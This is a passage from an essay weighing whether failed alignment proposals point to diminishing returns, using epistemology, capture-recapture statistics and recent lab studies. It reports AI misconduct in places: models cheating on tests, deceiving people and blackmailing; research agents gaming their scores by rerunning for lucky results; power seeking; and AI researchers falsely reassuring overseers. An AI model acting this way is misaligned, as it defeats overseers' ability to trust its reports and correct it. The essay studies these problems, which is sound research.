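Finally, researchers choose what to work on, and few write about a part of the problem they consider solved. If a field solved nine of its ten problems and everyone moved to the tenth, it might publish as many objections as ever. Researchers also leave the field. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. If optimists tend to leave, the remaining critics will mostly be people who expect to find flaws. Selection can also reduce the number of objections, since researchers who get nowhere with a hard problem may stop publishing them, as ARC did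 with its reporters.

### Which objections to count

Shah's general worry is that training may produce a system that behaves well only in the circumstances its designers considered. This worry applies to every proposal, so if it counts as a break, every proposal is broken from the day it appears. The number of broken proposals then measures only how many proposals people have written down.

Christiano cannot demand a complete story, because nobody can specify each of a model's billions of parameters, so he adds detail a limited number of times and then accepts the story as plausible enough. Another commenter on his essay set out five possible standards for a scheme. The lowest requires only that a team can explain how the scheme is supposed to work. The middle one, which is roughly Christiano's, requires that the team has tried hard to think of a plausible failure and found none. The highest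 also requires a written argument from concrete premises that are each very likely to be true.

A proposal can pass the lowest standard but fail the middle one. Critics who raised their standards over time would therefore report more breaks even if the proposals were getting better. Christiano thought it was fine not to draw a sharp line, as long as the most plausible remaining failure became less plausible over time. That is a sensible way to run a research programme, but it makes the raw number of failures almost useless as evidence of progress.

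### A recipe for breaking every version

A long list of objections is much stronger evidence against convergence when somebody can explain why the list will never end. Philosophers' attempts to define knowledge are a good example.

Knowledge was traditionally defined as justified true belief, meaning that you know something if it is true, you believe it, and you have good reason to. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems*, Edmund Gettier published cases in 1963 that convinced almost every specialist that the definition was wrong, and many attempts to repair or replace it followed. In one case, Smith shows you a new Ford and its bill of sale. You conclude that either Smith owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, although you have no idea where Brown is. Smith was lying about the car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Your belief is justified, but it is true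 only by luck.

One repair required that the belief come from a reliable method. This fails for a driver with good eyesight who looks at a real barn without knowing that three out of four apparent barns in the district are only fronts. Another repair required that no further evidence would undermine the belief. Zagzebski's *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems* (1994) showed that this version either rules out every false belief in advance or fails like the others.

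In Zagzebski's example, a doctor diagnoses a virus from clear symptoms and a blood test. An unknown second virus caused the symptoms, and the antibodies in the blood test come from an old infection. But the patient also caught the first virus a few days ago, too recently for it to affect the evidence. The diagnosis is correct, but none of the doctor's evidence comes from the infection that makes it correct.

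All these cases follow the same recipe:

1. Take a belief that meets the proposed conditions but is false through bad luck.
2. Change some unrelated fact so that the belief turns out to be true.

The recipe produces a counterexample to any definition of knowledge as true belief plus a condition that makes truth likely but doesn't guarantee it. It therefore refutes even definitions nobody has proposed yet, which thirty years of separate counterexamples couldn't do. Once philosophers have the recipe, they learn almost nothing new from another counterexample of this kind.

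The recipe still depends on a premise that philosophers can reject. Zagzebski describes three options. Philosophers could strengthen justification until it guarantees truth, though few are willing to. They could loosen the connection between justification and truth so much that lucky true beliefs count as knowledge, or they could add a condition about luck. Each option gives up something that people wanted from the original definition. Designers escape impossibility proofs in the same way. Thornley, for example, responded to the theorems about shutdown by dropping the assumption of complete preferences.

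Some recipes in alignment have the same form. For any list of forbidden acts in a rich domain, a critic can look for the best option just outside it. For any scheme that judges an AI only by its behaviour, a critic can describe a system that predicts the judge. Both recipes are strong reasons to expect that more patches of the same type won't converge. But each covers only one family of proposals, and neither covers a scheme that examines an AI's internal workings. Shah's worry covers every family, but it isn't a recipe in this sense because it gives no method for constructing the particular failure.

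Definitions must also meet a stricter standard than most machines, since a single odd case refutes a definition of knowledge, while an engineer can often accept a fault that almost never occurs. This is less reassuring when the AI is searching, as a powerful optimizer may seek out the rare case because it scores well there.

### Patches that anticipate new cases

Most proposals have no such recipe against them, so we have to look at the quality of their patches. Scientists can similarly rescue almost any theory from a failed prediction by adding an assumption, so the philosopher Imre Lakatos, in *Science as Successful Prediction* (1970), proposed judging a series of theories instead of each one alone. A series is *progressive* if each new version predicts something unexpected and experiments confirm some of those predictions. Otherwise it is *degenerating*.

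The prediction has to be really new. If someone sees one white swan, concludes that all swans are white, and then finds more white swans, Lakatos doesn't count this as progress.

A penalty for cocaine, added after a penalty for heroin, fails the test because it covers only the case that prompted it. KataGo's extra practice did a little better. The retrained program resisted the attack it had trained against, but not a variant with a larger ring of stones. Mozilla's decision to freeze a whole class of objects in Firefox passed because it also stopped later escape attempts by AI models. Wu and Tang's penalty for illegitimate shortcuts also passed, at least in small models, because it caught cheating programs even though none of its examples were about programming.

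The theorem for prover-estimator debate is a new claim about stable arguments, but nobody has confirmed it in a trained system. Lakatos would therefore call this version of debate theoretically but not yet empirically progressive.

We should be careful with this test for two reasons. First, new theories are usually "born refuted", in Lakatos's phrase, because they inherit many of the old theory's problems. Open objections to a young proposal are therefore normal, and it may take years to see which ones mattered. Second, Lakatos held that scientists shouldn't count a theory as refuted until they have a better one. That rule makes sense for physicists, who can keep using a flawed theory in the meantime, but a developer who relied on a flawed safety scheme for lack of a better one would still be in danger.

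### How researchers interpret the record

The strongest pessimists don't base their case on the number of failed proposals. In *The Problem* (2025), Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, including Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, write that they expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. They argue that AI won't stop at human ability, will probably pursue goals and will probably have the wrong ones. They point out that within a year, Go AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. If general ability jumped like that, a new kind of flaw might first appear only shortly before the AI could resist correction, leaving designers little time to patch it.

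Garriga-Alonso disagrees about the time available. He thinks alignment is easier than people expected because developers "can fail at it many times and still be OK". He argues that progress has been smooth, and that powerful models need so much capital that no new one will suddenly gain a decisive advantage. Past breaks can't settle this disagreement, which is about whether the cycle can continue for long enough.

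Commenters on Christiano's essay argued similarly about bridges. One said that most possible bridge designs would fall down, but that anyone who bet on real bridges to stay up would reliably win money. Another replied that this bet wins only because somebody knows how to design a bridge that stands, and nobody can yet sketch a safe superintelligence. A third pointed out that bridges often fell for thousands of years before engineers had exact models. A long record of collapses was compatible with eventual success, but those early builders could watch their failures and build again.

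In 2021 Christiano saw his own record as a sign of progress. Ten years earlier, alignment had seemed much harder to him, almost hopeless. Since then he had come to think that people could judge an AI's actions instead of their outcomes, and could use AI assistants to judge better than any person. He admitted that he had often rediscovered what others already knew. He also told a critic that his hopes for new alignment techniques might account for only 25–50% of the total risk. They disagreed more about whether "winging it" would work until early AI systems had completely changed the situation.

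Christiano now sounds more worried. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) cites "the continued difficulty of alignment" and rapid advances in capability as reasons to fear an irreversible loss of control very soon. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), the introduction to a November interview, summarizes his view that fixing reward hacks and building better graders should help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

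The outlook is better if there are several approaches. If three independent approaches each had a 40% chance of working, there would be a 78% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.6³). But real approaches probably aren't independent, and developers would also have to know which one had worked.

The most encouraging recent evidence comes from Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. In *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026, he says he was nervous in early 2025, when models trained heavily with reinforcement learning were cheating on tests and deceiving people. Anthropic measured such behaviour with an AI agent that tries to provoke it and a second model that judges the result. By this measure, each of the company's main releases over the next six months was better than the last. Simple additions to the training data reduced one group of failures, including blackmail,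 to almost zero, where it stayed in later models. Leike concludes that alignment "increasingly looks solvable".

He also says that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what current models do. Once they can't, improving a model would be like raising its score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. His team spent much of 2025 on tasks without clear right answers and made little progress. He hopes instead to build an AI that is as good as people at alignment research and more trustworthy, and let it solve the harder problem.

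A commenter pointed out that human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes. If a thousand copies of one model do the research and also check it, they may all miss the same flaw. Their failure to raise objections would then be little better evidence that a proposal is sound than one critic's failure to raise any.

Evan Hubinger, who now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, accepts most of Leike's evidence about current models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, published in November 2025, he calls these models "pretty well aligned". But he argues that developers have met only the easy versions of the main problems. In the misaligned models they have caught so far, the bad reasoning was easy to see, and people could still check the models' work.

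Hubinger estimates the risk from each way a model might come to have bad aims, which makes the record more informative than a total would. In early 2024 he gave a 5–10% chance that a model would become catastrophically misaligned just from learning to predict text. He and his colleagues had argued in 2023 that such training should produce a predictor, not an agent with its own goals. Much larger models have borne this out, so he has lowered the estimate to 1–5%. This is the kind of confirmed prediction that Lakatos wanted. But he put the danger from training AI to pursue goals in the world over long periods, for example by running a company, at 20–25%. Developers have done little of that training, so he doesn't think their success with current models is much evidence about this danger.

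Other researchers have drawn more hope from the same progress. Transformer reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Hubinger is less optimistic. According to Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?*, in September 2026 he put the risk at more than 10% within a decade and said there was no clear solution for superintelligence.

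In terms of the ten flaws, Leike and Hubinger agree that repairs are removing the ones critics can currently find, and that superhuman systems will bring others that today's tests can't detect. Leike expects the new flaws to arrive gradually enough for developers to adapt their safeguards, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect people won't get the chance. Hubinger wants to find some of these flaws early by deliberately building models that are misaligned in ways researchers know how to check. He thinks researchers can now just barely run such experiments on long-term goals.

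## What real diminishing returns would look like

Alignment researchers may one day find fewer flaws in one another's proposals. That could mean few flaws remain. It could also mean that critics have found all the flaws that current methods can reveal, that they have stopped looking, or that the systems have become too complicated for them to see what is wrong.

The formula *F* = *N* × *p* × *E* is consistent with all of these. In the table, critics find two flaws a year in each of three proposals, but the reasons for that rate differ.

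| Reason for the low count | Flaws left (*N*) | Average chance of finding each, per unit of effort (*p*) | Effort (*E*) | Finds per year (*F*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few flaws remain | 10 | 2% | 10 | 2 |
| Methods are exhausted, or critics can't see further | 40 | 0.5% | 10 | 2 |
| Critics have stopped looking | 40 | 2% | 2.5 | 2 |

Ending research on all three proposals would leave 10 flaws in one and 40 in each of the others. A new method would help where the existing ones no longer find flaws, and paying critics would help where people have lost interest. Stopping does little harm only when few flaws remain, and even 10 could be too many.

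AI reviewers can also stop too early. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested language models on code files containing one to nine known security flaws each. In files written in C, Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the flaws when there was one per file but only 39% when there were nine, or about three and a half per file. Newer models may be more thorough, but a short list of faults from an AI is poor evidence that there are no others.

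### Slow progress can leave a large risk

Returns to research usually fall long before a field runs out of problems. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt considers fields with many separate problems, some thousands of times harder than others. If the hard problems are no more valuable on average than the easy ones, each doubling of total effort yields roughly the same benefit. An extra unit of effort therefore achieves half as much after every doubling, even while most problems remain.

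In one of Cotton-Barratt's examples, a field has 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, and researchers divide their effort equally among those they haven't solved. They solve 16 with the first 200 units of effort and 58 with the first 1,000. By then the return on an extra unit has fallen by about three-quarters, although 42 problems remain. With the next 1,000 units they solve 23 more, and the return falls by less than a third. The steeper decline came in the middle of the work, so it didn't show that the field was nearly finished.

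Alignment may fit this pattern badly. Cotton-Barratt excludes fields in which one discovery matters far more than the rest, and alignment could be such a field. In a related essay, Cotton-Barratt lists writing down a concrete description of our values as a problem of unknown difficulty. The benefits of alignment research may also not be additive, since an AI with 99 of its 100 flaws repaired could still cause a catastrophe through the last one.

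Falling returns can still be a reason to stop waiting, but a different one from safety. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when to launch a superintelligent AI if the only aim is to give people alive today as many years of life as possible. People have an average of 40 years left without it and 1,400 with it, unless the launch kills everyone. Research lowers that risk by a fixed proportion each year:

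*P*(*t*) = *p*₀ × *e*⁻ʳᵗ

Here *p*₀ is the risk today, *t* is the number of years people wait and *r* measures the speed of safety research. Waiting also costs lives, because people keep dying of other causes. If *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one, Bostrom's formula for the best date implies that people should launch when the risk has fallen to

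(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

The starting risk *p*₀ affects how long people should wait, but not the risk they should finally accept, which depends on how fast research is going. The table gives results for a starting risk of 80%.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best time to wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.9 years | 1.0% |

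When the risk falls by only 1% a year, the best choice in the model is to launch, even though this would probably kill everyone, because waiting longer would reduce the risk so little. A developer who says that safety research has reached diminishing returns could be describing the top row or the bottom row.

The model also treats the speed of research as fixed. If progress is slow because a method is exhausted, a better method would increase *r*, and the acceptable risk would fall from 69% towards 3%. Bostrom lets the speed vary in a more detailed version. In that version, research speeds up once people can study a finished system, then slows after they have solved the easiest problems, when the risk may still be high.

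The answer also depends on whose interests are counted. Bostrom leaves out future generations and says the analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the danger from AI against other threats to humanity. On this approach, waiting another year is worthwhile only if that year's research lowers the risk from AI by more than the risk the other threats pose during the year. If the other threats carry a 0.2% risk each year and research removes a tenth of the AI risk each year, waiting stops being worthwhile once the AI risk falls to about 2%. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent.

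### Costlier searches and milder flaws

If few flaws remain, finding the next one should take more work. Cryptographers and software testers can measure this work in computing time, and alignment researchers could at least record the hours they spend on each break. But the work also increases when a search method is exhausted, even if many flaws remain. Flaws in Firefox had become hard to find by fuzzing before AI models found hundreds of them in 2026. One way to tell these cases apart is to fund searches by several unrelated methods. If argument, experiments and formal proof all become slower at finding breaks, the slowdown is less likely to come from exhausting a single method.

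Later flaws might also be milder, with early breaks defeating a whole proposal and later ones affecting only unusual cases. This would be reassuring if severe flaws are easier to find. If severity is unrelated to how hard a flaw is to find, as Cotton-Barratt assumes for the value of research problems, the remaining flaws are as bad on average as the ones already repaired. Severity can also change, since a flaw that causes a rude answer in a chatbot could do much more harm in an AI that runs a company.

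A proposal that survives when its critics become much more capable has passed a harder test. When Anthropic's AI searched for attacks on the AES cipher, it improved an attack on a reduced version but didn't break the full one. How much this should reassure us depends on how capable the searcher is. If a new searcher has an independent 80% chance of finding each flaw, it would miss a single flaw 20% of the time, but if there were three, it would miss them all only 0.8% of the time. A clean result is therefore strong evidence against many flaws but weaker evidence against one.

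The same limit applies to safety tests. Bostrom imagines a test that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 10% risk would pass nine times out of ten, and one with a 20% risk would pass eight times out of ten. Tests like this expose terrible systems but can't easily distinguish a fairly dangerous system from one twice as dangerous.

### Counting repeated discoveries

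When two critics find the same flaw, the overlap helps estimate how many flaws both have missed. Biologists use the same idea to estimate animal populations. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and check how many in the next catch have marks. This method is called *capture-recapture*. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) reports that software engineers have used it since 1992 to estimate how many faults an inspection has missed.

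Suppose one team finds 20 flaws in a proposal and another finds 15, with 12 flaws on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the flaws, its 15 imply a total of 25. In general,

*N* ≈ (*n*₁ × *n*₂) / *m*

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers each team found and *m* is the number they share. Together the teams found 23 different flaws (20 + 15 − 12), so about 2 remain unseen. If they had shared only 3 flaws, the estimate would be 100. They would have found 32 of these, leaving 68 unseen.

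The estimate is unstable when the numbers are small. With 2 shared flaws instead of 3, it would rise to 150, and with 4 it would fall to 75. A correction by the statistician Douglas Chapman adds 1 to each of the three numbers and subtracts 1 from the result, which turns the estimate of 100 into 83 and barely changes the estimate of 25. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) compared six models in simulated code inspections and found that Chapman's was the best guide to whether a program needed another inspection.

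Few companies had any such guide. El-Emam and Laitenberger cite a review in which inspections found only 57% of defects on average. They also cite a survey at Hewlett-Packard in which more than half of respondents had never reinspected anything. At AT&T, some modules weren't reinspected even when the data warranted it. In all these cases, discoveries would have stopped because people stopped inspecting.

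The method did worse in tests on real inspections than in the simulations. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* (1997) found that no model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors and that the estimates were substantially too low.

One likely cause is that inspectors overlook the same things. Suppose a proposal has 100 flaws, but both teams use a method that can detect only 25 of them. If one team finds 80% of those 25 and the other finds 60%, they will find 20 and 15 flaws, with about 12 in common, the same numbers as in the reassuring example. The formula again gives an estimate of 2 remaining flaws, when there are actually 77.

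Medical researchers have the same problem when they use overlapping records to count cases of a disease. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that the doctors who record diagnoses for a national hospital database often report the same cases to other databases, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too small. Researchers therefore recommend using at least three sources, because they can't measure how much two sources depend on each other from those two alone. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, which covers deaths at work in Norway, notes that nobody can directly test whether sources are independent or whether every case is equally easy to find.

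The repeated ideas in the ELK contest have the same weakness. Teams that share neither training nor assumptions would provide better evidence.

With many observations, testers can instead measure how often they still see new kinds of failure. The *Good–Turing estimate* divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If 12 kinds of failure occurred exactly once in 1,000 test sessions, the next session has about a 1.2% chance of revealing a new kind. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper limit on this probability that remains valid whenever testers stop. The limit also works when a computer judges whether a failure is new by comparing its description with earlier ones. But it applies only to sessions that resemble the tests, and it doesn't show how bad the unseen failures are or what an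 AI might find if it searched for them.

### Critics with the same blind spots

AI models could supply thousands of critics, but those critics may not be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Two models from different companies agreed on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

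*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the errors rise and fall together. For human forecasters the figure is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. If the errors are equally large, averaging the forecasts of *k* forecasters with correlation *ρ* is worth as much as averaging those of

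*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent ones. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and a hundred are worth only 1.3. A hundred people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 4.8.

These studies used older models, and they measured answers and forecasts, not searches for flaws. A model told to look in an unusual place may find something other models missed.

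### Problems with a common structure

A long list of flaws can disappear quickly if the flaws have a common cause. In a domain with correlated coverage, such as mathematics, learning the right structure can repair many of them at once. People can master many branches of mathematics, for example, although they didn't evolve a separate ability for each.

The early attempts to reason about burglar alarms and earthquakes lacked such a structure. They used *nonmonotonic logics*, which, unlike ordinary logic, allow a new fact to cancel an earlier conclusion, and they needed a separate rule for each exception.

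A causal model needs only a few numbers. Suppose that each day there is a 0.1% chance of a burglary and a 0.2% chance of an earthquake. A burglary sets off the alarm 95% of the time, an earthquake sets it off 30% of the time, and nothing else does. If the alarm rings, the chance of a burglary is about 61%. If you then hear that there was an earthquake, the chance falls to 0.3%. This drop follows from the same four numbers, so nobody had to write a separate rule for it. With ten possible causes, the model needs 20 numbers, while a list of rules for every combination could need 1,024.

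No one could have predicted from the number of special cases that a different kind of model would make them unnecessary. Alignment could progress just as suddenly if researchers find the right structure.

*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) provides a more modest case, reporting that a few recurring patterns account for most failures of language models. Letting a model run short programs can remove mistakes in arithmetic, unit conversion, counting and dates all at once. The paper also notes that researchers have counted the patterns found so far but haven't measured how that number grows as they examine more failures from a single setting. If the number levelled off, they could be more confident that they had found most of the patterns there.

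A patch that covers cases its designers never considered is a good sign, provided those cases are new. They may not be if the people who choose the tests share the designers' idea of what counts as different. The patch may also depend on something that stops being true in a more capable system.

It's still unclear how much structure human values have. If an AI must learn 100 independent details and has a 99% chance of getting each one right, it has only a 37% chance of getting them all right. If the details all follow from one idea that it has a 99% chance of learning, it has a 99% chance of getting them all right. Researchers may not need to capture every human value. They could look for a smaller set of aims that has a common structure and is enough to make a powerful AI safe.

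### When no failure story comes to mind

If Christiano had tried for a while and couldn't tell a plausible story of how a proposal could fail, he would stop searching, ask why that seemed impossible, and try to write an argument that no such story exists. He regards such an argument as a much more distant goal, and he expects experiments to replace more of the theoretical work along the way. If he had a precise algorithm and still couldn't think of a failure story, he would build the algorithm and see how it worked in practice.

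When a critic stops finding flaws in a proposal, the proposal may be sound or the critic may have run out of ideas. Trying to write an argument that the proposal works helps to distinguish these cases, because it gives other people premises and steps to examine. For example, someone who tries to prove that no thief can deceive a vault's cameras must state what thieves can do, and another person may notice an ability that is missing. Even a failed argument can show where to look next.

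Such an argument also lets readers track how the assumptions change. If later versions of a proposal depend on weaker assumptions that developers can test, the proposal is probably improving, as debate did in response to obfuscated arguments. But counting assumptions can mislead. Five independent assumptions that are each 95% likely have a 77% chance of all being true, which is better than one assumption that is 60% likely. A designer could also shorten the list by assuming only that the AI is honest, or by solving an easier problem.

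The argument may be wrong. The main theorem about prover-estimator debate had a faulty definition for a year, and SIKE's security proof relied on a problem that turned out to be easy. Christiano's condition is a better reason to stop than a lack of reported breaks, but someone outside the team still has to check the argument.

### What automated researchers can repair

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published by Anthropic in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten common kinds of bad behaviour in small language models. For each one, five AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours.

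Each agent read a survey of earlier research and described a training method in a short paper before seeing any results. Once another AI had approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score. All five could read one another's results and build on them. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement each method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

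A model that rose from 60% to 80% on a test would score 0.5. The agents tried to increase the geometric mean of the scores across three to five tests, which is zero if any test shows no improvement, so they could not gain by fixing only the easiest one. The table gives the best result for each behaviour.

| Behaviour | Methods tried | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flawed measure of success | 44 | 96% |
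| Saying something it knows is false | 163 | 82% |
| Obeying instructions hidden in data | 151 | 79% |
| Helping with disguised harmful requests | 152 | 67% |
| Letting demographic groups affect its writing | 170 | 60% |
| Violating privacy | 209 | 57% |
| Seeking power | 162 | 41% |
| Making claims a source doesn't support | 200 | 40% |
| Hiding uncertainty | 188 | 39% |
| Agreeing with a user's false beliefs | 221 | 26% |

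For all ten behaviours, the leading method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further tests also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Training against only one test did not produce a method that generalized.

The agents also did better than experienced people. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours, and for each of the seven the agents beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. But the comparison was uneven, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts and so was partly due to luck. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

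In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version had an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released version, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training.

All ten of the selected repair methods made the models worse at following detailed instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 percentage points, and the main scores don't include these losses. The safeguard against such losses could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. The agents also cheated on 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly by repeating a run hoping for a luckier score. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating.

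The results also show how an automated search can exhaust one idea. To stop models agreeing with false beliefs, 98% of the methods trained the models on better answers they had written themselves, following a well-known earlier paper. The agents sometimes switched to an approach that worked better, but their methods became less varied over time. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a model judged sufficiently new, the scores were as good or better. In a separate set of open-ended conversations, the new method was much better at reducing power seeking but worse at reducing agreement with false beliefs. The 26% in the last row may therefore reflect the limits of one family of methods rather than the best that AI researchers can do.

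Even where tests exist, Chen and colleagues expect some repairs to be much slower. Some failures may appear only after an AI has worked for days. Experiments that test for these failures take a long time, so alignment could improve more slowly than capability.

### Errors that nobody catches

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that when research has no reliable test, automated researchers could convince people that a dangerous AI is safe, even without meaning to deceive anyone. If people reward research that looks right to them, training removes only the mistakes they notice. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, or use arguments that nobody can follow. And they can produce so much work that reviewers have less time to check each part.

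Even if every paper reports its result correctly, people can become far too confident when they combine the results. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new AI isn't secretly pursuing its own aims. Suppose the chance that it is doing so starts at 50% and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and there is still a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are worthless. The chance that the AI is secretly pursuing its own aims is then about 5%, roughly 50 times as high.

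Human researchers make shared mistakes too. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the ether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers can't rely on this kind of correction, because the experiment that exposes a mistake might be the release of a dangerous AI.

Their argument applies most strongly to judgements such as whether a set of tests is representative, which Chen and colleagues made themselves instead of leaving to their agents. A flaw that an AI points out is also easier to check than its assurance that no flaws remain.

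Bowkis and colleagues suggest measuring how much reviewers miss. An AI would plant errors in a collection of research papers, and people with AI assistants would try to find them. Suppose the reviewers found 18 of 20 planted errors, along with 9 genuine ones. If they find the same share of both kinds, there were about 10 genuine errors and one is left. The estimate would be too low if the planted errors were easier to notice than the genuine ones. Researchers could reduce this problem by planting copies of real mistakes that earlier reviewers had missed.
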